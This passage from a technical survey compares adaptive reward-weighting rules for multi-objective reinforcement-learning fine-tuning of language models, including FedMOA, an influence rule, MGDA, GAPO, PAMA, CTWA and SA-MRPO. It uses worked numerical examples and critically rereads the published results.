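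Making shares proportional to $1/w_m$, without the exponential, would limit the damage by giving the same two clients 29% and 71%. This would still favour the wrong client if its weight fell because of slow progress or repeated failure. Sending the server each client's average accuracy would address the ambiguity directly, but Wang and colleagues designed the method to keep raw rewards on the client, and accuracies on problems of different difficulty are not comparable.

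### Recovery from a weight of zero

FedMOA's additive update can raise a weight from zero. The client computes the accuracy gradient separately from the other components' gradients, so accuracy has a signal even when its weight is zero. Its weight becomes positive again as soon as its signal exceeds the average signal of the components with positive weight.

A multiplicative update cannot do this. Lu and colleagues multiply each weight by an exponential of its signal and then rescale the weights to sum to one:

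$$w_k\leftarrow\frac{w_k\exp(\tau c_k)}{\sum_j w_j\exp(\tau c_j)},$$

where $\tau$ is the step size. Their signal compares different components' gradients, but the form of the update works with any signal. Zero times anything is zero, so a component that starts with no weight never gets any. A positive weight never becomes exactly zero, apart from rounding, but it can become so small that recovery takes a very long time.

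Suppose both updates start from equal weights, use a step size of 0.01 and receive the early signals for 100 steps, followed by the signals after saturation. The additive update brings the accuracy weight to zero at the ninth step, keeps it there, and has put all the weight on format by the end of the early stage. After the signals change, it takes about 35 steps to bring the accuracy weight back to 1/3. The multiplicative update leaves the accuracy weight at about 0.0003 after the early stage and then takes about 387 steps to bring it back to 1/3. The additive update recovers faster because the projection discards any fall below zero, while the multiplicative update has to reverse the whole accumulated difference between the signals.

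Over a short early stage, the multiplicative update is safer than the additive one. After nine early steps, the weight on accuracy is still 0.22 with the multiplicative update but zero with the additive update.

Lu and colleagues prove that their weights cannot become arbitrarily unequal if the sum of all the step sizes is finite. With $K$ components, gradients of length at most $C$, and step sizes that sum to $\ell$, the ratio of two weights can grow by a factor of at most $\exp(2KC^2\ell)$. They recommend equal starting weights and shrinking step sizes. The guarantee rules out a collapse to exactly zero, but it provides little protection in practice. With three components, a maximum gradient length of 1, and step sizes that sum to 1, the factor is about 400, which would allow the weight on accuracy to fall from 1/3 to about 0.001. The bound again depends on the square of the gradient length,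 this time inside an exponential, so doubling the maximum length raises the factor to its fourth power.

### Floors, normalised gradients, smoothing and resets

The simplest protection is a floor, a minimum weight for the primary objective. To apply it under the additive rule, the client subtracts the floor from accuracy's updated weight, projects all the weights onto a simplex that sums to one minus the floor, and adds the floor back. Only one number in Carreira-Perpiñán and Wang's algorithm has to change for this. Suppose the weights are 0.32, 0.35 and 0.33, with accuracy first, the signals are 2, 10 and 6, and accuracy has a floor of 0.3. The new weights are 0.30, 0.38 and 0.32. Without the floor, they would be 0.28, 0.39 and 0.33.

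The floor may have to be fairly high. In the earlier group of four responses, GRPO began to reinforce wrong but well-formatted answers once format had more than half the weight. A floor of 0.5 would prevent this in that group, but a floor of 0.3 would not, because format could still reach 0.7. If accuracy really has converged, a high floor does little harm, because accuracy has no influence in groups where every answer is correct, whatever its weight. The floor also limits the server's amplification. With two clients and a floor of 0.5, the shares can be no more unequal than 27% and 73%.

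A floor on accuracy's weight does not correct the signal that pushes the weight down. Whenever the rule would take the weight below the floor, it stays at the floor, so the developer has in effect set it by hand. The floor also doesn't help with groups in which all the answers are wrong, because format alone determines the update for those groups.

Another remedy is to divide each signal by the lengths of both gradients, which makes it a cosine between −1 and 1. The multiplicative learning-rate rule does the same, and Baydin and colleagues found that it usually worked better than the additive rule. With three components and a step size of 0.01, no weight can then change by more than about 0.013 per step. In the early example, no weight would change if all three components were equally consistent, so accuracy would no longer lose weight just because its gradient is shorter.

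Dividing by the gradients' lengths also removes the behaviour that Wang and colleagues wanted. Under their rule, a saturated reward loses weight mainly because its gradient has become short. If the rare formatting failures all push the model in the same direction, format's cosine stays high after saturation, and accuracy gains no weight. Noise also lowers the cosine, because random errors in successive gradients make both vectors longer without changing their average inner product much. Suppose the noise in accuracy's gradient has 100 times the squared length of the true gradient. Accuracy's average cosine is then about 0.01. If format and tags each have a cosine of 0.5, accuracy's weight drops by 0.0033 per step and falls from 1/3 to zero in about 100 steps. When a batch has no correct answers, accuracy's cosine is undefined, and the sensible choice is to skip the weight update.

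Averaging the signals before adding them to the weights is of limited help against noise. While no weight is at zero, an additive rule already sums every past signal. A running average spreads each signal over several steps without changing its eventual contribution, so the weights move less abruptly but end up in almost the same place. Setting the weights directly from a running average, or pulling them back towards fixed values at every step, would gradually reduce the influence of old errors.

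Both would still need a long average. Pesme and colleagues show that, when Pflug's test is applied to a quadratic loss just after a reduction in the learning rate $\gamma$, the averaged inner product is almost equally likely to be positive or negative unless the average covers on the order of $1/\gamma^2$ steps. Training levels off in about $1/\gamma$ steps. With a learning rate of 0.01, and ignoring constant factors, the test needs 10,000 steps of averaging to detect that training has levelled off, which happens within 100 steps. In their least-squares experiment, the test cut the learning rate far too often, even with an initial wait of 10,000 steps, and training almost stopped.

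Chee and Toulis report better results. In their simulations, the region where the test statistic tends to decrease closely matched the region where the parameters settled, and halving the learning rate at each detection was competitive with established methods in many settings. Their general theorem shows that the test eventually detects convergence but does not rule out earlier false alarms, so the two sets of results are compatible. Errors also do less harm when adjusting reward weights, because one wrong signal changes the weights slightly and a later one can reverse the change, whereas the learning rate in these tests can only go down. Still, the less favorable result makes it doubtful that a few dozen steps of smoothing could separate convergence from noise.

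Pesme and colleagues propose a different test, based on how far the parameters have moved since the last reduction in the learning rate. On an image-recognition network, the test lowered the rate at around epoch 140, close to the best hand-tuned choice of 150. It is hard to adapt to reward weights because all the reward components share the same parameters, so the distance moved does not show which component has stopped improving.

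Smoothing does not help with slow early progress, because the early signals are consistently below average, not just by chance. Resets do help. If a client restores equal weights after the format and tag rewards have saturated, accuracy gains weight immediately instead of first having to recover from zero. FedMOA's resets at the start of each round have this effect if the auxiliary rewards saturate in the first round. However, they also erase any useful adjustment, so the client has to repeat it each round. Keeping the weights fixed until the auxiliary rewards level off would avoid the early loss without repeated resets, similar to the waiting period at the start of Pflug's test.

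Baydin and colleagues suggest a gradual alternative for learning rates, in which training moves from the adapted value to a fixed one:

$$\gamma_t=\delta(t)\,\alpha_t+(1-\delta(t))\,\alpha_\infty.$$

Here $\alpha_t$ is the adapted value, $\alpha_\infty$ is the fixed one, and $\delta(t)$ falls from 1 towards zero. In preliminary experiments, mixing the two values made the method less sensitive to the hypergradient step size. Applied to reward weights, it would guarantee that the weight on accuracy eventually returned to a chosen value. But with the example schedule $\delta(t)=1/t^2$, the adapted value has only 1% of the influence by the tenth step, so almost the whole run would use fixed weights. A slower decline would allow more adaptation but also give the weight on accuracy more time to fall. Either way, the developer has to know a good fixed weighting in advance, which an adaptive rule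 was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Using accuracy as the outer objective

All these remedies leave the self-comparison in place. The alternative derived earlier makes accuracy the outer objective, so the signal for component $k$ becomes the inner product of accuracy's new gradient and component $k$'s previous gradient.

In the early example, the signals of 2 for accuracy, 10 for format and 6 for tags correspond to gradient lengths of about 1.4, 3.2 and 2.4, if each component's gradient stays the same from one step to the next. Suppose accuracy's gradient has a cosine of 0.2 with format's and 0.1 with tags'. The new signals are about 2, 0.9 and 0.3, and the weights change by +0.009, −0.002 and −0.008. Accuracy now gains weight where the self-comparison would have cut it by 0.04. Gradient length still affects the signal, but a component's own gradient now enters once instead of twice.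 If format's cosine with accuracy were 0.5, its signal would be about 2.2, and it would gain weight even faster than accuracy. That may be right for the next step, since training on format would then improve accuracy more than training on accuracy would.

The two rules differ most when one reward disrupts another. Suppose accuracy and format both push a shared parameter upwards, with gradients of 1 and 4, and the step overshoots the best value for accuracy. Accuracy's gradient is now −1, and format's is 3. The first rule multiplies each reward's old gradient by its own new one, which gives signals of −1 for accuracy and 12 for format. It therefore moves 0.065 of weight from accuracy to format, even though format caused most of the overshoot. If accuracy is the outer objective, both old gradients are multiplied by accuracy's new one. The signals are then −1 and −4, and 0.015 of weight moves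 from format to accuracy.

If every response in the new batch fails, all the signals are zero and the weights don't change, which is better than accuracy's weight falling by 0.053 per step. The weights also stop changing once accuracy has converged, even if an auxiliary reward still needs to improve. A floor for that reward, or the weighted outer objective described earlier, would address this.

Noise remains a problem, although the two gradients come from different responses. In their large-scale runs, Xu and colleagues reused the same experience for both the update and the measurement to save computation. Nobody appears to have tested this version on reward weights for a language model. Comparing it with FedMOA's original rule, with and without a floor, would show how much of the method's benefit depends on the self-comparison.

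## Weight rules that compare the gradients of different objectives

Comparing the gradients of different reward components can show whether training on one reward helps or harms the others. Lu and colleagues published such a rule in September 2025, five months before FedMOA. They tested it on mathematics with Qwen3 and DeepSeek models in the first version of the paper, and added a database-query task and models from the Mistral and Llama families in a later revision.

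### The influence rule

At each training step, the rule computes every component's gradient on the same batch and gives component $i$ an influence score:

$$I_i=\nabla J_i\cdot\sum_{k=1}^{K}\nabla J_k=\|\nabla J_i\|^2+\sum_{k\neq i}\nabla J_i\cdot\nabla J_k.$$

The squared length measures how strongly the component still pushes the model, and the remaining terms measure how much that push would help or harm the other components. The rule uses this score as the signal in the exponential weight update described earlier, with step size $\eta/\mu$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\mu$ is a constant that limits how quickly the weights move. The new weights then apply to the same batch of responses.

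Lu and colleagues derive this rule by finding the weights that would most improve the unweighted sum of all component scores after one step. A first-order approximation makes that sum linear in the weights, and a penalty for moving far from the previous weights produces the exponential. The result is a one-step hypergradient, except that both gradients come from the parameters before the step. The outer weights are fixed and equal, so accuracy counts no more than any other component in the outer objective.

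Suppose the gradients for accuracy, clarity and brevity all have length 1. The cosine between the accuracy and clarity gradients is 0.5, and the brevity gradient is at right angles to both. The influence scores are then 1.5, 1.5 and 1. If the weights start equal and $\eta/\mu=0.01$, they would reach 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 after about 139 steps.

If a near-duplicate of the brevity reward replaces clarity, the scores become 1 for accuracy and 2 for each brevity reward, and accuracy's weight falls to 0.11 over the same number of steps. Adding redundant auxiliary rewards can therefore shift weight away from the primary objective, even if none of them conflicts with it.

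The derivation requires the gradient to be additive across components. Lu and colleagues preserved additivity for REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, by removing the penalty for drift away from the reference model from each reward and raising the clipping limits so high that they had practically no effect. GRPO's division by the standard deviation still breaks additivity. To save computation, the rule uses gradients from only the middle layers (10 to 25).

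Their convergence analysis consists of the bound on weight ratios described earlier, which does not show that the weights approach good values. They used a decaying learning rate in the main experiment to meet the bound's condition on step sizes. Their later tests on other datasets and models used a constant rate, for which the bound eventually becomes useless.

### Accuracy gained weight

In the main experiment, Lu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on Math500, a set of competition problems. The weight on brevity quickly fell from 1/3 to about 0.2, and most of the difference went to accuracy, whose weight kept growing. They attribute this to difficulty, since the model can shorten its answers quickly but needs continued learning to become more accurate.

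Agreement between rewards may explain it at least as well. They also trained models on one reward at a time and found that the accuracy-only and clarity-only models kept similar output probabilities, while those of the brevity-only model steadily diverged from both. Accuracy and clarity would then raise each other's influence scores, as in the example with weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The brevity reward also does not saturate in the usual way, because it compares each response with the average length of earlier ones. The standard tightens as responses get shorter, so many groups should still contain both passes and failures.

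The results below list accuracy, response length in tokens, and clarity, in that order, averaged over the Pareto-optimal checkpoints of each run. RLOO is a variant of REINFORCE that subtracts the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt from each response's reward. The fixed weightings are the three described earlier, which give accuracy a weight of 0.5, 1/3 or 0.25 and split the rest equally.

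| Weights | GRPO | REINFORCE | RLOO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, accuracy-focused (0.5) | 0.836 / 831 / 0.948 | 0.764 / 1375 / 0.830 | 0.815 / 1100 / 0.905 |
| Fixed, balanced (1/3) | 0.830 / 861 / 0.960 | 0.760 / 1336 / 0.850 | 0.820 / 847 / 0.937 |
| Fixed, efficiency-focused (0.25) | 0.835 / 842 / 0.950 | 0.755 / 1361 / 0.825 | 0.830 / 824 / 0.940 |
| Influence rule | 0.836 / 650 / 0.980 | 0.802 / 1202 / 0.868 | 0.820 / 701 / 0.980 |

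Under GRPO, the rule made responses about 22% shorter than the best fixed weights did, at the same accuracy. Under REINFORCE, it improved all three measures, while under RLOO its accuracy was one point below that of the efficiency-focused weights. Oddly, the rule produced the shortest responses while giving brevity only about 0.2 of the weight. The accuracy-focused setting gave brevity a similar weight but produced much longer responses, so the final weights alone do not explain the difference.

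The rule reached its Pareto-optimal checkpoints in 6.1 fewer steps on average, a reduction of about 9%. Each GRPO run with the rule took about 24 hours on eight H200 processors, compared with 14 hours for the hypervolume method described below, which needs no separate gradients. Taking fewer steps therefore probably did not reduce training time.

For the other datasets and models, Lu and colleagues present plots and report better trade-offs with the influence rule than with fixed weights. One task, SafeSQL, rewards database queries for returning the right data and for resisting attacks that insert malicious commands. The gains were limited on Ministral-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where shorter answers consistently reduced accuracy. Lu and colleagues suspect that these models either had little left to learn or lacked the capacity to improve on all objectives at once.

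### Rewarding a wider Pareto front

The second method keeps the developer's weights fixed. It measures the hypervolume of the results so far, which is the volume of all outcomes above a chosen reference point that at least one checkpoint matches or beats on every objective. With two objectives, this is an area. If the reference point is zero on both objectives and the best checkpoint so far scores 0.8 and 0.4, the area is 0.32. A new checkpoint scoring 0.7 and 0.6 increases it to 0.46, a gain of 0.14.

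After each step, Lu and colleagues test the model on validation problems and compute the gain in hypervolume, $\Delta HV$. They then multiply every reward in the next batch by

$$m=0.5+1.5\tanh(\Delta HV).$$

A checkpoint with no gain gives a multiplier of 0.5, and the multiplier approaches 2 as the gain grows. A gain of 0.14 gives about 0.71. All components share the multiplier, so their relative weights do not change. The method rewards whatever the model does after a good checkpoint, without identifying which responses produced the improvement.

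For Qwen3-8B on Math500, the results were as follows, again giving accuracy, length and clarity.

| Algorithm and weights | Fixed weights only | With the hypervolume multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, accuracy-focused | 0.832 / 701 / 0.962 | 0.850 / 619 / 0.970 |
| GRPO, balanced | 0.832 / 687 / 0.935 | 0.825 / 683 / 0.955 |
| GRPO, efficiency-focused | 0.837 / 650 / 0.970 | 0.840 / 731 / 0.967 |
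| REINFORCE, accuracy-focused | 0.789 / 837 / 0.977 | 0.805 / 827 / 0.988 |
| REINFORCE, balanced | 0.798 / 872 / 0.994 | 0.788 / 837 / 0.978 |
| REINFORCE, efficiency-focused | 0.778 / 676 / 0.985 | 0.790 / 618 / 1.000 |
| RLOO, accuracy-focused | 0.827 / 677 / 0.965 | 0.829 / 813 / 0.940 |
| RLOO, balanced | 0.820 / 720 / 0.940 | 0.823 / 639 / 0.955 |
| RLOO, efficiency-focused | 0.830 / 565 / 0.967 | 0.843 / 700 / 0.980 |

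The multiplier improved all three measures in four of the nine comparisons and worsened all three in none. Lu and colleagues repeated each REINFORCE run three times because convergence varied so much, and reported the fastest. The balanced REINFORCE run received larger multipliers than the other two but gained least, which they attribute to overly aggressive updates. That explanation makes sense if the multiplier acts mainly as a variable learning rate.

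Under standard GRPO, however, the multiplier should have almost no effect because it cancels in the advantage, as doubling both weights did in the earlier group of four responses.

Lu and colleagues' published algorithm multiplies the rewards before the GRPO update. Dividing by the standard deviation would cancel this multiplier, but verl, the open-source library they used for training, has a documented setting that turns the division off. They do not list this change in their table of training settings.

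The multiplier could still have two small effects. Libraries often add a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, and in another library, NVIDIA's *nemo rl.algorithms.grpo*, the default is 0.000001. With a standard deviation of 0.3, changing the multiplier from 0.5 to 2 would then change the advantages by about five parts per million. The penalty for drifting from the reference model could matter slightly more if the software subtracts it after applying the multiplier, because the multiplier would then change the reward but not the penalty. But the penalty's coefficient was only 0.001, so a difference of 10 in total drift between two responses would change their scores by 0.01 relative to each other.

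If the multiplier did cancel, each pair of GRPO results compares two runs of effectively the same method. The differences within pairs, up to 1.8 points in accuracy and 82 tokens in length, then indicate how much results vary by chance. The best GRPO result in the table, 0.850 with 619 tokens, may be due to chance. RLOO does not divide by the standard deviation, so the multiplier can affect its updates. The multiplier can also affect REINFORCE unless the software normalises rewards across the batch.

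### Directions that improve every objective

The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), which Jean-Antoine Désidéri introduced in 2009, addresses a different problem. Instead of estimating which component deserves more weight, it looks for an update that improves all of them. It chooses the weights that make the combined gradient as short as possible:

$$\min_{w}\Big\|\sum_{k}w_k\nabla J_k\Big\|^2,\qquad w_k\ge0,\qquad\sum_kw_k=1.$$

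The allowed combinations form the convex hull of the gradients, and the solution $d$ is the point in it nearest to zero. Every gradient's inner product with $d$ is at least $\|d\|^2$, because otherwise moving slightly from $d$ towards that gradient would give a point even nearer to zero. A small step along $d$ therefore improves every objective, unless $d$ is zero. In that case, no direction improves all of them to first order, and the model is at a Pareto stationary point.

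MGDA can give most of the weight to the objective with the shorter gradient. Suppose accuracy's gradient is (4, 0) and format's is (0, 1). MGDA gives accuracy a weight of 1/17, or about 0.06, and format the other 0.94. The combined direction is about (0.24, 0.94), which improves both objectives at a rate of 0.94. With equal weights, accuracy would improve at a rate of 8 and format at 0.5.

The imbalance gets worse as format saturates. If format's gradient shrinks to length 0.1, accuracy's weight falls to about 0.0006, and both objectives improve at a rate of only 0.01. If format's gradient reaches zero, the shortest combination is zero and training stops, even if accuracy could still improve. FedMOA and the influence rule do the opposite, giving more weight to objectives with longer gradients.

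*Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (GAPO; Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by dividing each gradient by its length, or by its squared length, before finding the shortest combination. In the example, dividing by length gives the two rescaled gradients equal weights, and accuracy improves four times as fast as format. Dividing by squared length makes accuracy improve 16 times as fast. GAPO therefore favours objectives with long gradients, on the assumption that these still need work. A gradient of exactly zero would need separate treatment because it cannot be divided by its length.

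They trained Mistral-7B to be helpful and harmless, using PPO and gradients from only the last layer. The learned models that provided the training rewards also scored both qualities in the evaluation. The table shows results on held-out prompts from the training dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF.

| Training method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Harmless responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 2.33 | 1.78 | 69.2% |
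| Helpfulness only | 9.52 | −11.77 | 38.9% |
| Harmlessness only | −7.21 | 13.05 | 99.5% |
| MGDA | 7.34 | 5.94 | 79.6% |
| GAPO, dividing by length | 7.48 | 7.92 | 83.8% |
| GAPO, dividing by squared length | 7.67 | 6.81 | 82.2% |

Both versions beat MGDA on both scores, and again on a second dataset, HH-RLHF. With GPT-4o as judge, dividing by length worked much better than dividing by the squared length. The model trained only for harmlessness refused most prompts, so a high score on one measure is not enough to judge a model by.

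With only two objectives, dividing each gradient by its length makes the search for the minimum-norm combination unnecessary. The point closest to zero on the line between two vectors of equal length is always the midpoint, so both weights are always one half. The most successful version of GAPO in this experiment was therefore a fixed, equal weighting of normalised gradients. Its gain over MGDA is evidence that correcting gradient lengths helps, but testing the minimum-norm search would require at least three objectives.

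Computing separate gradients for a model with billions of parameters takes a lot of computation. He and Maghsudi (2025), in *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models*, avoid this by replacing gradients with advantages. They prove that the length of the combined gradient is at most the size of the combined advantage times a factor that does not depend on the weights, and then minimise the combined advantage. For $n$ objectives and $d$ parameters, the number of operations needed to find the weights falls from the order of $n^2d$ to the order of $n$. With 10 objectives and 10 billion parameters, it falls from about a trillion to about 10.

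PAMA sets negative advantages to zero, so the combined advantage is the smallest one. A response with advantages of 1.2 for accuracy and 0.3 for brevity gets 0.3. A correct response that is longer than average gets zero and does not contribute to the update. If every response in a group has the required format, the format advantage is zero for all of them, so the model learns nothing from that group, even about accuracy.

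He and Maghsudi prove that their method, PAMA, converges to a Pareto stationary point, but minimising the upper bound can stop learning too early. Suppose one response is correct but long, with an advantage of 1 for accuracy and 0 for brevity, and another is short but wrong, with 0 for accuracy and 1 for brevity. If PAMA combines the advantages separately for each response, both responses get a combined advantage of zero. Yet making the correct response more likely would improve accuracy and making the short one more likely would improve brevity, so a single step could improve both objectives unless the two changes conflict.

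In the original experiment, which used the 125-million-parameter GPT-2, PAMA achieved higher rewards for positive sentiment and length than fixed weights did across eight trials. These rewards suit the method because they are continuous and far from saturated. When Lu and colleagues reimplemented PAMA for mathematics, accuracy stayed between 0.34 and 0.38, and responses averaged more than 1,900 tokens against a limit of 2,048. These results are consistent with PAMA discarding most of its training signal, but differences between the reimplementation and the original may also have affected them.

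### Why easy objectives advance while accuracy falls

In February 2026, the lead researcher on the influence rule published a less favourable test of it. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, trained three Qwen models of 1.5 to 1.7 billion parameters for accuracy, brevity and clarity. They compared seven existing methods, including equal fixed weights, MGDA, PAMA and the influence rule. On some models, every method improved some objectives while others got worse or failed to improve, which Lu and Jiang call cross-objective interference. On one of the two Qwen2.5 models, both fixed weights and the influence rule quickly sacrificed accuracy for shorter and clearer responses.

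Their explanation uses the covariance between rewards, which is positive when two rewards tend to be high on the same responses. Consider an idealised update that multiplies each response's probability by $\exp(\eta s)$, where $s$ is its weighted score, and then rescales the probabilities. For a small $\eta$, the average reward of component $m$ changes by approximately

$$\Delta J_m\approx\eta\,\mathbb{E}_x[\mathrm{Cov}(r_m,s)],\qquad \mathrm{Cov}(r_m,s)=\sum_jw_j\,\mathrm{Cov}(r_m,r_j).$$

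A component improves if responses with high total scores also tend to score well on that component. Suppose two of ten responses are correct, and both are long. Six of the eight wrong responses are short. Accuracy's variance is 0.16, brevity's is 0.24, and their covariance is −0.12. With weights of 1/3 on accuracy and 2/3 on brevity, accuracy's covariance with the total is −0.027 and brevity's is 0.12, so the total score rises but accuracy falls. Accuracy would improve only with a weight above 0.43.

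The danger is greatest while correct answers are rare and the model can easily satisfy the auxiliary reward without them. It can also appear partway through training, because the covariances depend on the responses the model currently produces. Lu and Jiang illustrate the result with a model that chooses between short wrong answers and long correct ones. If the short answers score 1/3 more and $\eta$ is 0.1, the short answers' share of responses grows from 10% to 90% in about 132 steps, and accuracy falls at every step.

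The gradient measurements are harder to reconcile with this explanation. Lu and Jiang found that the cosines between different objectives' gradients were mostly non-negative and moved towards zero, so the objectives did not appear to conflict. But if the true gradients never opposed one another, a small step along any positively weighted sum of them could not reduce any objective. Noise may have hidden the conflict. For example, if two gradients have a true cosine of −0.5 and unrelated noise makes each one's squared length 101 times as large, the measured cosine is about −0.005.

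The influence rule can make this problem worse. When Lu and colleagues compute all the gradients from the same responses, part of each inner product comes from pairing each response with itself. If the responses push the parameters in nearly unrelated directions and with similar strength, that part is proportional to the covariance between the rewards. In the example of ten responses, the covariance with the unweighted sum is 0.04 for accuracy and 0.12 for brevity. When the self-pairing part dominates the inner products, the rule therefore moves weight to brevity, even though accuracy is the component at risk.

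Lu and Jiang's own method, Covariance Targeted Weight Adaptation (CTWA), corrects in the opposite direction. It measures the covariance between each reward and the advantages used in the update, then smooths the measurement over recent steps. If the result $\bar c_m$ falls below a target $c_m^*$, the component gains weight:

$$\log w_m\leftarrow\log w_m+0.05\max(0,\,c_m^*-\bar c_m).$$

The targets were 0.15 for accuracy and 0.08 for each auxiliary reward. With GRPO advantages and the weights of 1/3 and 2/3 above, accuracy's covariance is −0.1, so its weight grows by about 1.3% per step. Brevity's covariance is 0.45, well above its target, and its weight does not change. If the mix of responses stayed the same, accuracy would stop falling after about 40 steps, ignoring the smoothing. The method needs no separate gradients, so it adds very little computation.

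Lu and Jiang report their results as curves. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, CTWA kept the highest accuracy and was competitive on brevity and clarity. On the two Qwen2.5 models, CTWA was slightly less accurate at step 500 than a method based on Lagrange multipliers, but its responses were shorter and clearer. PAMA and two other methods kept higher accuracy than CTWA on those models with GRPO, though PAMA did not improve brevity or clarity. CTWA's accuracy weight grew much faster than its other weights, and all three covariances stayed positive on Qwen3-1.7B-Base.

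The higher target for accuracy partly explains this growth. Lu and Jiang describe the three objectives as equally important, but their targets make CTWA protect accuracy more strongly than the other two. The equal fixed weights did not include this preference, so a fairer comparison would also include fixed weights that favour accuracy.

A target can also be impossible to reach. Under GRPO, a reward's average covariance with the advantages cannot exceed its average standard deviation within groups, apart from small effects of the update itself. If accuracy varies in only one group in four, the limit is 0.125. Accuracy then cannot reach a higher target, and its weight keeps growing whether the other groups are all correct or all wrong. The weight of a saturated auxiliary reward can keep growing for the same reason. With 99% of responses well formatted and groups of eight, format's covariance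 is at most about 0.026, and its weight grows by at least 0.27% per step. Accuracy's weight grows relative to format's only if accuracy is further below its own target.

To explain why some models suffer more than others, Lu and Jiang study when training on the total score can maximize it. They show that this is easier if the model already gives the best response a high probability and if that response scores well above the alternatives. The result is hard to apply to long answers because any exact response has a tiny probability, which makes the constant in their guarantee negative. The inequality then holds trivially and gives no information about convergence.

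### Can fixed weights do as well?

The theoretical argument for changing the weights is that maximising a fixed weighted sum can never reach points in a dent in the Pareto front, as in the earlier example with three outcomes. Lu and colleagues argue that language-model training produces such dents because a model's average rewards are a highly non-linear function of its parameters.

Changing the weights does not automatically solve this. At a point inside a dent, a weighted sum can have zero slope along the front, but the sum rises on both sides, so a small disturbance moves the model away. To keep the model there, a rule would have to keep shifting weight towards whichever objective's score had just fallen. The influence rule does not use scores, so there is no clear reason it would do this. MGDA can stop in a dent because it stops at any Pareto stationary point, but the developer cannot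 choose which one. None of these experiments established that the front had a dent in the region that mattered.

The practical objection comes from multi-task learning, where one network learns several tasks by minimising a combined loss. In 2022, Vitaly Kurin and co-workers argued that simply adding the losses, with standard regularisation, matched or beat more complicated methods. Derrick Xin and co-workers reported that year that specialised optimisers gave no better trade-offs than a weighted sum with well-tuned weights. Both studies predate the current use of reinforcement learning on language models, and their conclusions may not carry over. The training examples in supervised learning don't depend on the loss weights, whereas in reinforcement learning bad early weights can make correct responses so rare that the model has little left to learn from.

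Still, Lu and colleagues' own results give the objection some support. Their hypervolume experiment included fixed-weight runs with a constant learning rate and normal clipping. The table compares the efficiency-focused runs in that group with two sets of runs from the influence-rule experiment, one using the influence rule and the other using the same fixed weights.

| Algorithm | Fixed weights, influence-rule experiment | Influence rule | Fixed weights, hypervolume experiment |
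|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.835 / 842 / 0.950 | 0.836 / 650 / 0.980 | 0.837 / 650 / 0.970 |
| REINFORCE | 0.755 / 1361 / 0.825 | 0.802 / 1202 / 0.868 | 0.778 / 676 / 0.985 |
| RLOO | 0.830 / 824 / 0.940 | 0.820 / 701 / 0.980 | 0.830 / 565 / 0.967 |

Under GRPO, fixed weights with the other training settings practically matched the influence rule. Under RLOO, they gave higher accuracy and much shorter answers than the influence rule, with slightly lower clarity. With REINFORCE, the balanced fixed weights reached an accuracy of 0.798, a response length of 872 and a clarity score of 0.994. The accuracy was almost as high as the influence rule's, and the responses were far shorter and clearer, though these figures come from the fastest-converging of three runs. Changing the learning-rate schedule and clipping therefore mattered about as much as changing the weight rule. Lu and colleagues also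 tried the influence rule with normal clipping, but it did better with clipping off.

Li and colleagues also compared applying fixed preferences between helpfulness and harmlessness to the rewards with applying them to normalised gradients. Normalised gradients mostly did better when the preference was 0.4 or 0.6, while ordinary fixed reward weights did slightly better at 0.2 and 0.8. Li and colleagues attribute the results at 0.2 and 0.8 to pursuing one main objective being simpler than balancing two conflicting ones. A developer who mainly wants correct answers is closer to that case.

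Tuning time also affects the comparison. Lu and colleagues tried three fixed weightings, but for the influence rule they searched over learning rates, schedules, clipping limits and values of $\mu$. A run takes 14 hours without separate gradients and 24 hours with them, so trying five fixed weightings takes about as long as three runs of the influence rule.

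## Weight rules that read reward statistics

The influence rule is slow because it computes a separate gradient for each component. On a tool-calling task with two rewards, *SAW* reports that the rule of Lu and colleagues raised the average GRPO step time from 69 to 180 seconds for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and from 119 to 344 seconds for a 3-billion-parameter one. With SAW's own rule, which sets the weights from the mean and standard deviation of each reward, steps took 70 and 122 seconds. Rules of this kind add almost no time because every training step already produces the reward scores. An average score also shows how much a component can still improve, which a gradient does not. But means and standard deviations cannot show whether training on one component helps or harms another.

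### Headroom raised to a power

*Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* introduces SA-MRPO, which keeps GDPO's separate normalisation and discounts components that are close to their maximum. For each component, it computes a saturation ratio $s_k$, which is 0 if the batch average is at the lowest possible score and 1 if it is at the highest. It then multiplies the developer's weight by the headroom raised to a power $\gamma$:

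$$\tilde w_k=w_k(1-s_k)^{\gamma},\qquad A_i=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\tilde w_k\,\frac{r_{k,i}-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}.$$

A final step normalises across the batch, as in GDPO. The method is identical to GDPO at $\gamma=0$, and a larger exponent moves more weight towards unsaturated components. Suppose accuracy averages 0.5 and format 0.95, so their headrooms are 0.5 and 0.05. With equal starting weights, accuracy's weight is 1.8 times format's at $\gamma=0.25$, 5.6 times at $\gamma=0.75$ and 10 times at $\gamma=1$.

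Such a shift can reverse the sign of a response's advantage. This is possible when a response is above average on one component and below average on another, and the more saturated component has the larger weighted advantage in absolute terms. Let $\chi$ be the ratio of the larger to the smaller, $b_1$ the headroom of the more saturated component and $b_2$ the headroom of the other. The sign changes exactly once as the exponent increases, at

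$$\gamma^\star=\frac{\ln\chi}{\ln(b_2/b_1)}.$$

In the earlier group of eight, separate normalisation with equal weights discouraged the correct but badly formatted response, whose advantages were 1 for correctness and −2.65 for format. If the batch headrooms are 0.5 for correctness and 0.05 for format, the threshold for $\gamma$ is $\ln 2.65/\ln 10$, or about 0.42. SA-MRPO therefore still discourages the response at $\gamma=0.25$ but encourages it at $\gamma=0.75$. The theorem applies to one response's advantage and does not imply that the whole parameter update changes direction.

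In this example, the model still learns from its occasional format failures, though less strongly. The weight reaches zero only when every response in the batch has the maximum format score, and then the format reward would not affect the advantages at any weight.

The headroom in the formula is the distance to the highest possible score, which the model may be unable to reach. If 60% of the training problems are beyond the model, as in the *GHPO* experiment, accuracy's headroom cannot fall below 0.6, and accuracy keeps most of its weight. An unreachable maximum can also keep weight on an auxiliary reward. One of SA-MRPO's length rewards equals 1 only for a response of zero tokens and falls to 0 at 4,000, so a model that writes 1,000 tokens scores 0.94 and can never reach 1.

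### Accuracy results for SA-MRPO

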